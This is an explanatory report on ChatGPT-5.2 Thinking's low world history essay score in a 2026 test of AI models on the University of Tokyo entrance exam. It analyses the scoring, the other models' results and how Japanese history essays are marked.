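# ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking's low world history essay score on the 2026 University of Tokyo entrance exam

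## What was the test, and how did ChatGPT score 15 out of 60?

The University of Tokyo is Japan's most prestigious university, and its entrance exam is among the country's hardest. On 27 April 2026 LifePrompt, a Tokyo company that helps businesses adopt artificial intelligence, announced that ChatGPT had outscored every applicant the university admitted that spring. The company had used ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking ("ChatGPT" for short), a model OpenAI released in December 2025 that reasons at length before it answers. ChatGPT earned 452 of 550 points on the exam for humanities applicants, where the top admitted applicant earned 434, and 503 on the exam for science applicants, where the top admitted applicant earned 453.

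Instructors from Kawaijuku, a large preparatory school, marked the written answers for LifePrompt and gave ChatGPT 15 of the 60 available points in world history. They reportedly found that its answers showed knowledge of the history but connected it weakly.

The fullest English account is The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* (2026), a Korean outlet's summary of a story in the Japanese business newspaper Nihon Keizai Shimbun (Nikkei). Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams* covers the same announcement from LifePrompt's side. The figure "15 out of 60" appears in neither article. It comes from multiplying a score rate of 25% (the share of available points earned) by the paper's 60 points, and both numbers depend on some interpretation.

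### How the exam adds up to 550 points

Applicants to the University of Tokyo sit two exams. The first is the Common Test, a nationwide machine-marked exam held each January, which roughly half a million people apply to take. The second is the university's own second-stage exam, which runs over two days in late February and asks mainly for written answers. Applicants choose one of six streams beforehand. Humanities I leads mainly to law, Humanities II to economics and Humanities III to letters. Science III leads to medicine and is the hardest stream to enter.

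The University of Tokyo's application guide for 2025 sets out how it scores humanities applicants, and the 550-point total matches news coverage of the 2026 exam. Applicants take eight Common Test subjects worth 1,000 points in all, which the university scales down to 110. The second-stage exam supplies the other 440: 120 for Japanese, 80 for mathematics, 120 for history and geography, and 120 for a foreign language, usually English. The Common Test therefore makes up only a fifth of the total. An applicant who drops 100 points on it loses 11 from the final score, and can lose as many on a single poor essay.

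For history and geography, humanities applicants choose two papers from world history, Japanese history and geography when they apply, and they have 150 minutes to answer both. The guide gives a combined total of 120 points without dividing it between the papers, so 60 points each is an inference, though a natural one for two papers taken in the same sitting.

Science applicants' points are divided differently, with 80 for Japanese, 120 for mathematics, 120 for two science subjects combined and 120 for the foreign language. They take no history exam at the second stage, so the world history mark could not have affected ChatGPT's score of 503.

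ChatGPT placed first in exam points, but these do not entirely decide admission. The university also considers school records, and it interviews Science III applicants and can reject them whatever their marks.

The University of Tokyo's official results for the previous year, *令和７(2025)年度 一般選抜（前期日程）第１段階選抜合格者成績及び第２次学力試験合格者成績* (2025), show that successful applicants to Humanities I scored about 360 points on average, and the best scored 438.5. The average successful applicant therefore lost about 190 points, nearly twice the 98 that ChatGPT lost in 2026.

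### LifePrompt and its earlier tests

Satoshi Endo founded LifePrompt in 2023, two years after graduating in engineering from the University of Tokyo. The company builds AI agents for businesses and organises their data so that AI systems can use it. In *AI時代の組織の形と身につけていくべき能力*, a talk to a Tokyo metropolitan education council, Endo (2025) presented university entrance exams as a measure of AI ability that most Japanese people know at first hand. He concluded that anyone can now cheaply hire a brain of University of Tokyo standard. LifePrompt sells such services, so it gains from high scores but has no obvious interest in reporting a very low one in world history, which is some reason to take that figure at face value.

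Endo's slides list five earlier rounds. LifePrompt ran the Common Test in July 2023, then both the Common Test and the University of Tokyo's exam in early 2024 and early 2025. In 2024 it used GPT-4, which fell short of the minimum passing score, according to Kyodo News. In 2025 it used o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which passed for the first time. Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* reports a similar rise on the Common Test subjects that Humanities I applicants usually take, from 66% in 2024 to 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026.

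Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) conflicts with other accounts of the 2025 result. It quotes a company official as saying that ChatGPT had not come within passing range "last year". The official also describes a two-year rise to the top, which fits a failure in 2024 rather than 2025, so "last year" is probably a slip in speech or translation. The same article reports that ChatGPT's score in mathematics for science applicants rose from 38 out of 120 in 2025 to a full 120 in 2026.

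No such comparison exists for world history. Endo's slides contain no marks, and the news coverage gives no world history score for 2024 or 2025, so the 25% could be higher than, lower than, or the same as o1's score. Instructors who marked in both years told Nikkei that the quality of written argument had improved significantly, but the example The Asia Business Daily relays is from mathematics, where ChatGPT had lost marks in 2025 for thin and faulty written explanations.

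### The procedure in 2026

In 2026, LifePrompt tested ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The Asia Business Daily describes them as each company's most advanced model and calls the test a joint study by Nikkei, LifePrompt and Kawaijuku. Most other outlets credit LifePrompt alone and mention only ChatGPT. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, promotes the series for professional knowledge work and claims gains in reading images and handling long contexts. Both abilities are relevant because the exam was given as images of dense Japanese text.

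According to Japan Forward's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exams* (2026), LifePrompt scanned the exam questions and gave them to the models as images. Kawaijuku's instructors then marked the written answers, and LifePrompt added the Common Test result to reach a total out of 550. In a separate test of GPT-5.2, Toshin, a rival preparatory school, typed the questions in as text and used images only for figures and tables, according to its *2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る* (2026).

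None of the news outlets gives the wording of the prompts or says whether LifePrompt told the models how long each answer could be. They also don't say how many times each model attempted a question, or which answer went to the instructors if there was more than one. A world history paper contains few essays, each worth many points, so one unlucky attempt could change the score a lot. The outlets don't report how many instructors marked each paper or whether they knew which model had written it.

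The April reports do not confirm whether ChatGPT had web access during the second-stage exam. LifePrompt blocked search engines when ChatGPT took the Common Test in January, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training, and the company may well have done the same for the second-stage exam. The reports also do not explain how the image-based procedure handled the English exam, which includes a listening test of about half an hour.

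### The results

The table below lists ChatGPT's known marks. Figures marked "about" are calculated from reported percentages. The Common Test entry is based on the assumption that the 97% score from January carried over to both tracks.

| Part of the exam | Humanities: points available | Humanities: ChatGPT | Science: points available | Science: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Test, scaled | 110 | about 107 | 110 | about 107 |
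| Japanese | 120 | no figure | 80 | no figure |
| Mathematics | 80 | 80 | 120 | 120 |
| World history | 60 | 15 | – | – |
| Second history or geography paper | 60 | no figure | – | – |
| Two science subjects | – | – | 120 | over 108 |
| English | 120 | about 108 | 120 | about 108 |
| **Total** | **550** | **452** | **550** | **503** |

ChatGPT got full marks in mathematics and scored above 90% in physics and chemistry. Its weak subjects on the University of Tokyo exam were Japanese and history, according to a Nikkei report cited by The Asia Business Daily.

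ChatGPT's Common Test results make its world history mark more surprising. Its lowest score across 15 subjects in January was 90%, in Japanese. If world history was among the 15, as it probably was given how many humanities applicants take it, ChatGPT got at least 90% of the machine-marked points in the subject. It got a quarter of the points on the written paper in the second-stage exam, held a few weeks later, where candidates compose their own answers instead of choosing among given ones.

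The other two models had no comparable collapse, as far as the published marks go.

| Model | World history | Japanese history | Humanities total | Science total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking | 25% (15 of 60) | no figure | 452 | 503 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80% (48 of 60) | 70% (42 of 60) | above 452 | 496 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no figure | highest of the three | above the pass mark | above the pass mark |

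Gemini earned more than three times as many points as ChatGPT on the same world history paper, under the same graders. Its score shows that a language model of that generation could do well on the paper and that Kawaijuku's instructors were willing to give a machine high marks. Claude had the highest mark in Japanese history, so it must have scored above Gemini's 70% there. The coverage does not give Claude's world history mark, so only ChatGPT and Gemini can be compared on that paper. Nikkei attributed the differences to the models' training data and characteristics, but this is a guess, since the test did not measure causes.

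### What the 60 points cover

Accounts differ on what ChatGPT's 25% score covers. The Asia Business Daily applies it to the world history subject, meaning the whole paper. Kyodo News applies it to "essay-style questions in subjects like World History", and Tokyo Weekender to essay-based history questions. The difference matters if some of the 60 points are for short factual answers, where a model with wide knowledge should do well. The application guide doesn't show how points are divided within the paper.

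Suppose ChatGPT got all the short factual answers right. If 25% is the mark for the whole paper, the 15 points include those answers, so the essays must have scored below 25%. If 25% is the mark for the essays alone, the short answers bring the total for the whole paper above 15.

| Points for short factual answers | Essay score rate, if 25% covers the whole paper | Whole-paper mark, if 25% covers only the essays |
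|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 15 of 60 |
| 5 | 18% | about 19 of 60 |
| 10 | 10% | 22.5 of 60 |
| 15 | 0% | about 26 of 60 |

If the factual questions were worth ten points, for example, and ChatGPT got them all right, then under the first reading it scored 5 out of 50 on the essays. Under the second, it scored 12.5 out of 50 on the essays and 22.5 out of 60 on the whole paper. ChatGPT may also have missed a factual question or two, which would make its essay score under the first reading slightly higher. With eight of the ten factual points, it would have scored 7 out of 50 on the essays, or 14%.

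The evidence better supports reading the 25% as a score for the whole world history paper. The Asia Business Daily's figures for Gemini, 80% and 70%, are also rates for whole subjects, and its source, Nikkei, took part in the study. Kyodo's looser wording uses the plural "subjects", which, read literally, would extend the 25% to Japanese history as well. The totals make that very hard to believe. Subtracting the Common Test, mathematics and English scores from ChatGPT's 452 leaves about 157 points for Japanese and the two history or geography papers. If those two papers were world and Japanese history at 25% each, they would account for 30 points, leaving about 127 for Japanese, which is marked out of 120.

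The 15 out of 60 is better read as ChatGPT's mark for the whole paper, including the factual questions. On that reading, its essays could have averaged more than 25% only if it scored below 25% on the factual questions, which is unlikely for a model that scored 90% or more on the Common Test.

### What world history cost in the total

If the world history paper counted towards the 452, it accounts for 45 of the 98 points that ChatGPT lost, or 46%, though it carried only 11% of the available points. ChatGPT earned 437 of the other 490 points, or 89%. Even with zero in world history, it would have scored three points more than the best admitted humanities applicant. At Gemini's rate of 80%, it would have scored 48 on the paper and 485 in total.

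This depends on which two papers LifePrompt added up, and the coverage does not name them. World history and Japanese history are the most likely pair, because they are the only papers for which any outlet printed marks. Human applicants must choose two papers when they apply, a few weeks before the exam. LifePrompt could instead have tested the model on all three and counted the best two, in which case the 25% world history score would have been left out of the total.

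The science total allows a partial check. Subtracting about 107 points for the Common Test, 120 for mathematics and 108 for English from 503 leaves 168 for the science subjects and Japanese. ChatGPT scored at least 108 of those in physics and chemistry, so it scored at most 60 out of 80, or 75%, in Japanese. If it also scored 75% on the longer Japanese paper for humanities applicants, it earned 90 points there. Subtracting those from the 157 points for Japanese and the two history or geography papers leaves 67. Since world history accounted for 15, ChatGPT must then have scored 52 out of 60 on the other paper.

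A mark of 87% would be surprising in Japanese history, since Nikkei said ChatGPT struggled with the history subjects, but less so in geography. ChatGPT may also have done better on the humanities paper in Japanese than on the science one. If it scored 83% in Japanese, it would need only 42 points on the second history or geography paper, which is what Gemini earned in Japanese history. The totals also fit if LifePrompt counted Japanese history and geography and left out world history, in which case ChatGPT would need to average about 56% on those two papers.

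The 45-point loss and the hypothetical 485 are therefore only probable, but the mark on the paper does not depend on the answer.

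## What did the 2026 world history questions ask for?

The news coverage of LifePrompt's test gives ChatGPT's mark in world history but not the questions. We therefore have no confirmation of the 2026 long essay's theme, its designated terms (words that candidates must use), its exact character limit, any source extracts, or the split of points between essays and factual answers. Essay questions that other Japanese universities set for 2026 entry show what this kind of question demands, but none of the examples below is from the University of Tokyo.

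Earlier University of Tokyo world history papers generally combined a long essay, several short essays and a set of factual questions answered in a word or two. In the early 2020s the long essay typically had a limit of 20 lines of 30 characters, or 600 characters, roughly 250 words of English. It usually came with a list of terms that candidates had to use at least once and underline. The format changes from time to time, so the 2026 paper may have differed.

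The closest match in length is an essay in *令和８年度一般選抜（前期日程） 歴史総合・世界史探究 標準解答例* (2026), the official model answers from Kyushu University, a national university in southern Japan. The model answer to the first question, worth 30 points, is a single 591-character essay on British trade and empire. The second question, worth 40 points, begins with items that need a few words at most, such as Thomas More, Robert Owen and London. A candidate can answer those from memory alone, while the essay also requires selecting facts and explaining how they fit together.

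### Planning an essay of 600 characters

A question on Osaka University's 2026 paper, which the preparatory school Kenshinkan reproduces in *2026年度 阪大世界史 第1問* (2026), asked candidates to explain the technological change that people made as the climate warmed at the end of the last ice age, some 10,000 years ago, and its effects on human society. These are two tasks, so a precise account of polished stone tools completes at most one of them. Kenshinkan labels the halves of its model answer "technological change" and "effects", and gives slightly more space to the effects.

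Kyushu's answer document does not include the question, but the answer suggests that the question also had two parts: how Britain built a commercial empire from the 17th century onwards, and how this affected the regions involved. The answer uses the terms Navigation Acts, slave trade, government bonds, Seven Years' War and monoculture (an economy that depends on a single export crop). A Tokyo question might designate terms like these, but Kyushu may not have required any of them.

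The candidate next needs a line of argument, ideally one sentence that could answer the whole question. Here it might be that trade made Britain rich, the profits led to wars with its rivals, and victory gave it an empire that kept Africa and the colonies poor. That sentence helps the candidate decide which facts to use and which to leave out, such as Isaac Newton's physics, which belongs to the right country and century but doesn't support the argument.

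The facts then go into groups that follow the argument. Kyushu's answer has roughly four: the defeat of Dutch competition, trade in Asia and the Atlantic, the wars with France, and the consequences for Africa and the colonies. Strict date order would work less well because the slave trade and the wars with France overlapped, and the essay needs the profits of trade to explain the wars.

Each designated term goes where it can explain something. "Government bonds" is probably the hardest of the five to place. A candidate who writes that Britain issued government bonds in the 18th century has used the term correctly but explained nothing. In Kyushu's answer, Britain kept winning its wars because the bonds allowed it to afford them. The terms are also clues, since a candidate who sees government bonds on a list about trade and colonies can guess that the examiners want an account of how Britain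 paid for its wars.

Finally, the candidate has to divide 600 characters among four groups, which leaves about 150 characters, or about two sentences, for each. Kyushu's answer has seven sentences averaging 84 characters.

### Facts and links in the model answer

The table below paraphrases Kyushu's answer sentence by sentence and separates the facts from the links between them. Most of these links are causal.

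| Sentence | Facts | Links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From the 17th century Britain colonised North America and the Caribbean, passed the Navigation Acts and fought three wars against the Dutch, who had prospered by carrying other countries' goods. | The laws and wars badly damaged Dutch trade and helped British trade to grow quickly. |
| 2 | Britain bought cotton textiles and tea through trading posts on the Indian coast. In the west it set up sugar and tobacco colonies. | The imports created a fashion for Asian goods. The colonies needed labour, so Britain traded in slaves. |
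| 3 | Firearms and textiles went from Europe to West Africa, slaves went to the colonies, and sugar and tobacco went to Europe. | Traders exchanged each cargo for the next, so the three routes formed one system, the Atlantic triangular trade. |
| 4 | These trades brought European countries large profits. | The profits caused competition and conflict between those countries. |
| 5 | Britain fought France on and off for more than 100 years. | Each war also involved fighting over colonies, which connects the wars to trade. |
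| 6 | Britain issued government bonds, won its wars with France and gained a decisive victory in the Seven Years' War. | The bonds gave Britain ample money for war, which explains the victories. The victories produced an empire centred on North America and the Caribbean. |
| 7 | Africa lost a huge number of people, and the colonies came to depend on single export crops. | The loss of people devastated African societies. Africa and the colonies became subordinate parts of an international division of labour and remained underdeveloped. |

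The fourth sentence takes up 58 of the essay's 591 characters. It contains no name, date or event, but without it the essay would describe trade in the first half and wars in the second without stating how they are connected.

Links can be much shorter than that. The Japanese phrase meaning "for that very reason", which connects profit to conflict, has five characters. The reason for the slave trade and the reason Britain could afford its wars take 14 characters each. Cutting links therefore frees very little space, and a candidate who is running out would usually do better to drop a fact.

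Without the links between events, the essay might read: "Britain passed the Navigation Acts and fought the Dutch three times. It had sugar and tobacco colonies, and it traded in slaves. It fought France for more than a century, issued government bonds and won the Seven Years' War. Africa lost many people." These statements are correct, and a reader who knows the period can supply the missing reasons, but the candidate has not shown that they know those reasons.

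### Shorter essays and comparisons

Short essays require the same work in less space. Osaka allowed about 150 characters for the question on the end of the ice age, and Kenshinkan's answer uses 154. The answer begins with the warmer climate, which changed plant and animal life and led people to shift from hunting and gathering to farming and herding. Farming encouraged them to settle, and a steadier food supply allowed the population to grow. Surpluses and accumulated wealth followed, then inequality and social classes, and finally states.

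The early steps in this chain have explicit causal wording, but the later ones mostly rely on a Japanese verb form that, much like "and" in English, can indicate either a cause or a mere sequence. Readers will probably understand that surplus food made inequality possible, but the answer does not state this explicitly, so a strict grader could withhold a mark that a lenient one would award.

Osaka's next question asked how iron tools affected Chinese society and the environment between the Spring and Autumn period and the Warring States period, again in about 150 characters. A candidate who knew only about the wars and rulers of those centuries would have had little to write. Kenshinkan's answer starts with farming. Iron tools allowed farmers to clear land and plough deeply, which raised farm output together with the spread of ox-drawn ploughs. The school notes that Osaka's essays often ask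 about effects on society as well as politics.

Official answers from Sophia University, a private university in Tokyo, sometimes put events in sequence without explaining how one led to the next (*２０２６年度一般選抜（ＴＥＡＰスコア利用方式） 記述式問題 解答例*, 2026). One 198-character answer traces the path from Indian nationalism to the creation of Pakistan. According to the answer, Britain partitioned Bengal to split the independence movement by exploiting hostility between Hindus and Muslims. Conservative Muslims then founded the All-India Muslim League, which supported Britain for a time but later came into conflict with the mainly Hindu Indian National Congress and moved towards a separate state. The answer does not explain why the League supported Britain at first or why its position changed, so a candidate presumably does not need to give a cause in every sentence to score well.

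Sophia's other answer, of 344 characters, compares the pilgrimage to Mecca with European integration. According to the answer, Muslims who travel to Mecca from many countries develop a sense of belonging to one large community. Economics, resources and security were the main reasons for European integration, but trust in shared European values also played a part. In both cases, a shared identity across borders makes solidarity possible. Separate accounts of the pilgrimage and the European Union would contain the same facts without making this connection. The answer then discusses the difficulty both communities face in including immigrants from other cultures.

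### What separated strong answers from weak ones

Osaka University's *令和８年度 一般選抜（前期日程） 解答例又は出題の意図 地理歴史（L・F）* (2026) includes examiners' comments on candidates' Japanese history answers. The subject is different, but candidates also had to write a historical essay within a character limit.

One question was about medieval estates, the private landholdings that spread across Japan from the late 11th century. Many candidates repeated their textbooks. Better answers said more about points such as the estates' privileges, which included tax exemption and the right to keep officials out. The examiners wanted candidates to go beyond naming these privileges and explain how the right to exclude officials expanded and made estates independent of the provincial government. The graders had a similar complaint about ChatGPT, so the fault is also common in human essays.

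The question was about estates, but a fair number of candidates wrote mainly about systems for allocating control of whole provinces, which the examiners had not expected. Such an answer can earn few marks even if it contains a lot of accurate history.

Another question asked about the livelihoods and technology of the Yayoi culture, which brought wet-rice farming to Japan. Candidates had to compare it with either the earlier Jōmon culture or cultures of the same period in Hokkaido and the southern islands. The examiners did not ask about burial customs or the rise of early states, and they stressed that candidates should keep to the question within the character limit.

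### How a marking scheme turns an essay into points

Japanese universities differ in how much they publish about their marking. Kyoto University's *令和8年度 一般選抜 解答又は解答例等及び出題意図 地理歴史（日本史探究）* (2026) gives model answers but states that others may be acceptable. For questions with no single appropriate answer, Kyoto publishes only the aim. It prints the points for its questions in the exam itself. The University of Tokyo does not appear to publish a marking scheme for world history, though this is unconfirmed. Coverage of LifePrompt's test does not describe the scheme Kawaijuku's instructors used either.

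A preparatory school that has no official marking scheme must make its own, usually by writing a model answer, dividing it into statements that deserve credit, and assigning points to each. It must also decide how to treat factual errors, missing designated terms and answers over the length limit. A model that types its answer can exceed the limit more easily than a human candidate, because the answer sheet has a fixed number of lines.

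Meiji University's *「解答」または「解答例」及び「出題の意図」* gives an official example of marks for connections, from a graduate-school entrance exam in Japanese history. Applicants read an English passage about the Dutch East India Company's arrival in Japan in 1609 and its negotiations with the ruler Tokugawa Ieyasu. Graders looked for four elements:

- the 1609 negotiations themselves
- the passage's challenge to the idea that Europeans led the relationship
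- the Europeans' difficulty in understanding Asian politics and trade networks
- the conclusion that diplomacy was a process of mutual adjustment

They gave weight to both covering all four elements and connecting them logically, so an applicant who listed the elements separately would meet only part of the standard.

Kyushu's essay can illustrate how much the design of a marking scheme matters. Kyushu has published only the total of 30 points, so the division of points below is invented. It reduces the model answer to six links, each with two supporting facts.

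| Link | Supporting facts |
|---|---|
| Laws and wars weakened the Dutch and helped British trade to grow | Navigation Acts; Anglo-Dutch wars |
| Plantations needed labour, which drove the slave trade | Sugar colonies; tobacco colonies |
| Profits from trade caused rivalry in Europe | Atlantic triangular trade; imports from Asia |
| Borrowing paid for the wars and made victory possible | Government bonds; wars with France |
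| Victory gave Britain an Atlantic empire | Seven Years' War; North American and Caribbean colonies |
| Their place in this system kept Africa and the colonies underdeveloped | African population loss; monoculture |

One grader might give one point for each fact and three for each link. A stricter grader might give five points for a link with both its facts, but only one point for the two facts without the link. Both schemes add up to 30 points, but an essay with all the facts and no links would get 12 points under the first and 6 under the second.

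| Answer | Separate points for facts and links | Stricter scheme |
|---|---|---|
| All facts and all links | 30 (100%) | 30 (100%) |
| All facts and three links | 21 (70%) | 18 (60%) |
| All facts and no links | 12 (40%) | 6 (20%) |
| The facts for three of the six links, and no links | 6 (20%) | 3 (10%) |

ChatGPT's score rate of 25% falls between the marks the two schemes would give an essay with all the relevant facts but no links. But the essays alone probably scored lower. If the factual questions were worth ten points and ChatGPT got them all right, the essays scored 10%, which is below both marks. A scheme that gave no credit for unconnected facts could produce a score that low. Otherwise, ChatGPT's essays must have had further problems, such as missing facts, material that did not answer the question, or penalties for length.

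### What human candidates score

The coverage gives no human marks for the 2026 world history paper, and no preparatory school's estimate is available. University of Tokyo totals show that successful applicants to Humanities I averaged about 360 of 550 points, or 65%, in 2025. The same rate in world history would be 39 of 60, which is only a rough guess at their average mark.

That is probably a little high, because strong applicants tend to do better on the Common Test than on the second-stage exam. If the average successful applicant earned 90% on the Common Test, or 99 of its 110 scaled points, they earned the other 261 points out of 440 in the second stage. That is 59%, which would be about 36 of 60 in world history.

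The true average could be several points higher or lower, since applicants score better in some subjects than in others and the 2026 questions may have been harder or easier than those of 2025. An average of 36 would be more than twice ChatGPT's 15 points and 12 points below Gemini's 48.

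## What did the graders find wrong with the essays?

The only reported criticism specific to ChatGPT's world history answers is that they showed "knowledge but weak logical connections", according to The Asia Business Daily. The newspaper also reported that some answers lost points for exceeding the required length, but it didn't say in which subjects.

The phrase is at best third-hand. Kawaijuku's instructors gave their assessment, presumably in Japanese, Nikkei reported it, and a Korean outlet summarised Nikkei's story in English. Any of them may have shortened or softened it. The English summary doesn't explicitly attribute the phrase to the instructors, though they marked the paper and are the obvious source. Neither Kyodo News nor Asia News Network quotes an instructor.

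The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exam After Failing Two Years Ago* gives a longer list of faults. The article, a write-up of a talk show on which the reporter Lee Hyunwoo discussed the result, says ChatGPT was weak at selecting and organising information, constructing sentences and understanding the intent of the questions in both world history and Japanese history. It doesn't attribute these points to the graders. Lee may have taken them from Japanese coverage of the instructors' remarks, or may have been interpreting the low mark. The article is also imprecise about the scores, saying ChatGPT scored highest of the three models without mentioning that Gemini beat it on the humanities exam.

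"Constructing sentences" is an odd complaint about a model that writes fluent Japanese, and it may be a mistranslation. The Japanese word *bunshō* means a piece of writing, while its Korean cognate *munjang* usually means a single sentence. If the remark was originally in Japanese, it was probably about how ChatGPT structured its essays, a criticism similar to "weak logical connections".

None of these outlets reproduces any of ChatGPT's world history answers, and no copy from LifePrompt, Kawaijuku or Nikkei has been found, so readers cannot check the graders' comments against the essays. With even one essay, they could count its characters, look for missing reasons and compare its content with the question.

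### What "knowledge" could mean

If the exam included short factual questions, as in earlier years, correct answers to them would have shown the instructors that ChatGPT knew names and events. Its essays may also have contained plenty of accurate history.

GMT8 Press' *Participating in the Japanese college entrance exam and achieving good results* (2026) identifies GPT-5.2 Thinking as the OpenAI model that took the Common Test in January, so the model that scored 97% across 15 subjects also wrote the essays a few weeks later. The Asia Business Daily's talk-show write-up reports that ChatGPT had no internet access. The write-up doesn't distinguish between the two exams, but it makes it more likely that the search block on the Common Test also applied to the second stage.

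Satoshi Kurihara, a Keio University professor who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, told Kyodo News that entrance exams currently focus on retaining knowledge and on calculation. If the graders' comment is accurate, the world history paper is an exception, because ChatGPT had the knowledge but still lost three-quarters of the points.

Accurate facts earn marks only if they are on the marking scheme. Judging by the invented schemes for the Kyushu essay, a mark as low as ChatGPT's probably reflects more than weak links. Its essays may also have left out facts that the graders wanted and included others that earned no marks.

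### Faults that the comment could cover

"Weak logical connections" could describe several faults, and a grader would correct each differently. The table gives an example of each fault from an imaginary essay on British trade and empire.

| Fault | Example | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts without causal links | The Navigation Acts and the decline of Dutch trade appear in neighbouring sentences, but the essay doesn't state that one contributed to the other. | The graders, on the most natural reading of their comment |
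| No overall line of argument | The essay explains the slave trade and the wars with France separately, but never connects the profits of trade to the wars. | Possibly the graders; the talk show mentioned poor organisation |
| Answer to a different question | The essay describes how Britain industrialised and leaves out the effects on Africa and the colonies. | The talk show only, as a failure to understand the questions' intent |
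| Terms without explanation | The essay mentions monoculture but not what it did to the colonies. | Nobody |
| Missing comparison or periodisation | The essay treats Britain's Dutch and French rivals alike and doesn't explain why one replaced the other. | Nobody |

Periodisation means dividing the past into periods and explaining what changed between them. A question that covers several centuries usually requires some periodisation, even if it doesn't ask for it directly. The 2026 question may not have required a comparison, so the last fault in the table is the most speculative.

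Missing causal links are the easiest fault to fix, because the writer can add a reason without changing the rest of the essay. An essay with no overall argument needs a new plan, because even if it explains every event correctly, the grader may be unable to sum up its answer in a sentence.

A grader might say that a well-argued essay has weak connections if it answers the wrong question, because its evidence has little to do with what was asked. This would explain the size of the loss better than missing links would, since an off-topic essay loses points for its facts as well as its links. But only the talk-show write-up reports that the essays answered the wrong question, and it partly blames the exam's many "tricky questions". The graders' reported phrase is better evidence of what they noticed, even if it doesn't explain the whole mark.

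The instructors may also have seen different faults in different essays, since their one phrase covers the whole paper. A long essay could fail because it has no argument, for example, and a short one because it leaves out a single reason.

### A list and an argument on the same subject

The two 71-word passages below were written for this report, and neither is by ChatGPT or a real candidate. They cover the second half of the Kyushu essay, from the wars with France to the effects on Africa and the colonies.

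**Passage that lists facts**

> In the 18th century Britain issued government bonds and fought France repeatedly. It won the Battle of Plassey in 1757 and captured Quebec in 1759. The Treaty of Paris ended the Seven Years' War in 1763. Britain held colonies in North America and the Caribbean and thus became a great empire. Slave ships took many Africans across the Atlantic. Monoculture also spread in the colonies, so the effects there were great.

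**Passage that links facts**

> Investors trusted British government bonds and lent cheaply, so Britain could afford longer wars against France. It used that money to win the Seven Years' War, which added Canada to its colonies in North America and the Caribbean. Sugar monoculture left the Caribbean islands dependent on imported food, and the slave trade drained West Africa of young workers. Both regions therefore supplied Britain's trade but built little industry of their own.

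The first passage has more names and dates, all correct. It also reads smoothly and uses "thus" and "so" where an argument would. But "thus became a great empire" only restates that Britain held colonies, and "so the effects there were great" doesn't identify any effect. A fluent model could easily produce sentences like these, and someone reading quickly might mistake them for reasoning.

The table shows the marks for both passages on the three links they cover, which are worth 15 of the 30 points. The first figure in each cell comes from the invented scheme with separate marks for facts and links, and the second comes from the stricter one.

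| Link | First passage | Second passage |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing paid for the wars and made victory possible | 2 / 1: it mentions bonds and wars but doesn't connect them | 5 / 5: cheap loans paid for longer wars |
| Victory gave Britain an Atlantic empire | 2 / 1: it mentions the war and the colonies but not who won | 5 / 5: victory added Canada |
| Their place in this system kept Africa and the colonies underdeveloped | 2 / 1: it mentions the slave trade and monoculture but no consequences | 5 / 5: the islands needed imported food, Africa lost workers, and neither built much industry |
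| **Total out of 15** | **6 / 3** | **15 / 15** |

Plassey, Quebec and the Treaty of Paris get no points under either scheme. The 13-word sentence about the two battles is correct, but a candidate could replace it with a 12-word one: "The bonds raised enough money for Britain to outlast and defeat France." That would add three points under the first scheme and four under the stricter one.

A historian might criticize the second passage for leaving out that Britain's victory also depended on its navy and allies, or that the slave trade affected some parts of West Africa far more than others. An entrance-exam grader would probably accept these simplifications in so short an answer, because the passage gives reasons that the grader can assess.

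### Whether the length deductions fell in world history

The Asia Business Daily's sentence about length deductions doesn't name a subject. World history is likely, because the sentence comes immediately after the world history mark in a paragraph on ChatGPT's weaker humanities subjects, and the long essay is an obvious candidate. But other University of Tokyo papers also restrict the length of answers. The Japanese history and geography papers normally do, and the English paper has often included a summary to write in a set number of Japanese characters. The article also covers Kyoto University's exams, so some of the deductions may have been made there.

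The penalty for exceeding the length limit would depend on Kawaijuku's rule. A grader could take off a point or two, ignore everything after the limit, or give the whole answer zero. Suppose the long essay carried 20 of the 60 points and scored zero for length. ChatGPT would then have earned its 15 points from the other 40, a rate of 38%, and a large part of the low mark would have come from the length penalty rather than the quality of its reasoning. A deduction of one or two points would explain little of the low mark.

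If the grader ignored the excess, a 690-character essay with a 600-character limit would lose its last 90 characters, or about one sentence. In Kyushu's model answer, the last sentence is the only one that explains the effects on Africa and the colonies, and it is worth five points under both invented schemes. An essay cut off before such a sentence would appear to stop before its conclusion, and a grader might fairly call it badly connected, so the two reported criticisms could overlap.

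### Gemini and Claude

The coverage gives marks for the other models' history answers but no comments from the graders. Gemini scored 48 out of 60. If ten of the 60 points were for factual questions and Gemini got them all right, it scored 38 out of 50 on the essays, or 76%. Under the invented schemes, an essay with every fact would still need at least four of the six links to score 76%, or five under the stricter scheme.

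Gemini's essays therefore almost certainly contained more of the connections that the graders wanted, unless the real scheme gave far more credit for facts. Gemini may also have understood the questions better or kept to the length limits, and it is impossible to tell from the mark alone which of these advantages it had. Claude has no published world history mark to support a similar inference. It did best of the three in Japanese history, although Toshin, which separately tested other versions of Claude and Gemini, found that the models tended merely to summarise the sources in that subject.

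### Praise for better written argument

The Asia Business Daily reports that the instructors praised ChatGPT's written argument as better than in 2025, but it doesn't connect the remark to history. The praise would seem hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's 25% on the history paper, which consists largely of written argument. In the newspaper's mathematics example, the instructors found ChatGPT's reasoning extremely sophisticated and its answers much closer to model answers than the year before.

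The instructors who praised the mathematics probably didn't mark world history, since preparatory-school teachers in Japan normally specialise in one subject. The general remark may also have covered all three models, so Gemini's history essays could have contributed to it. No 2025 world history mark is available for ChatGPT, but if it had scored 10% that year, a rise to 25% would be a large improvement and still a poor result.

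Argument in mathematics also differs from argument in a history essay. A mathematics question usually states what to find or prove, and each step must follow from earlier ones by accepted rules. A model can check its work as it goes, because a wrong step often produces a contradiction or an impossible value. In a history essay, the candidate must decide which of many true facts matter and which of several possible causes to emphasise, then fit the explanation into a few hundred characters. An essay that lists events without explaining why they happened can look complete because every statement in it is true.

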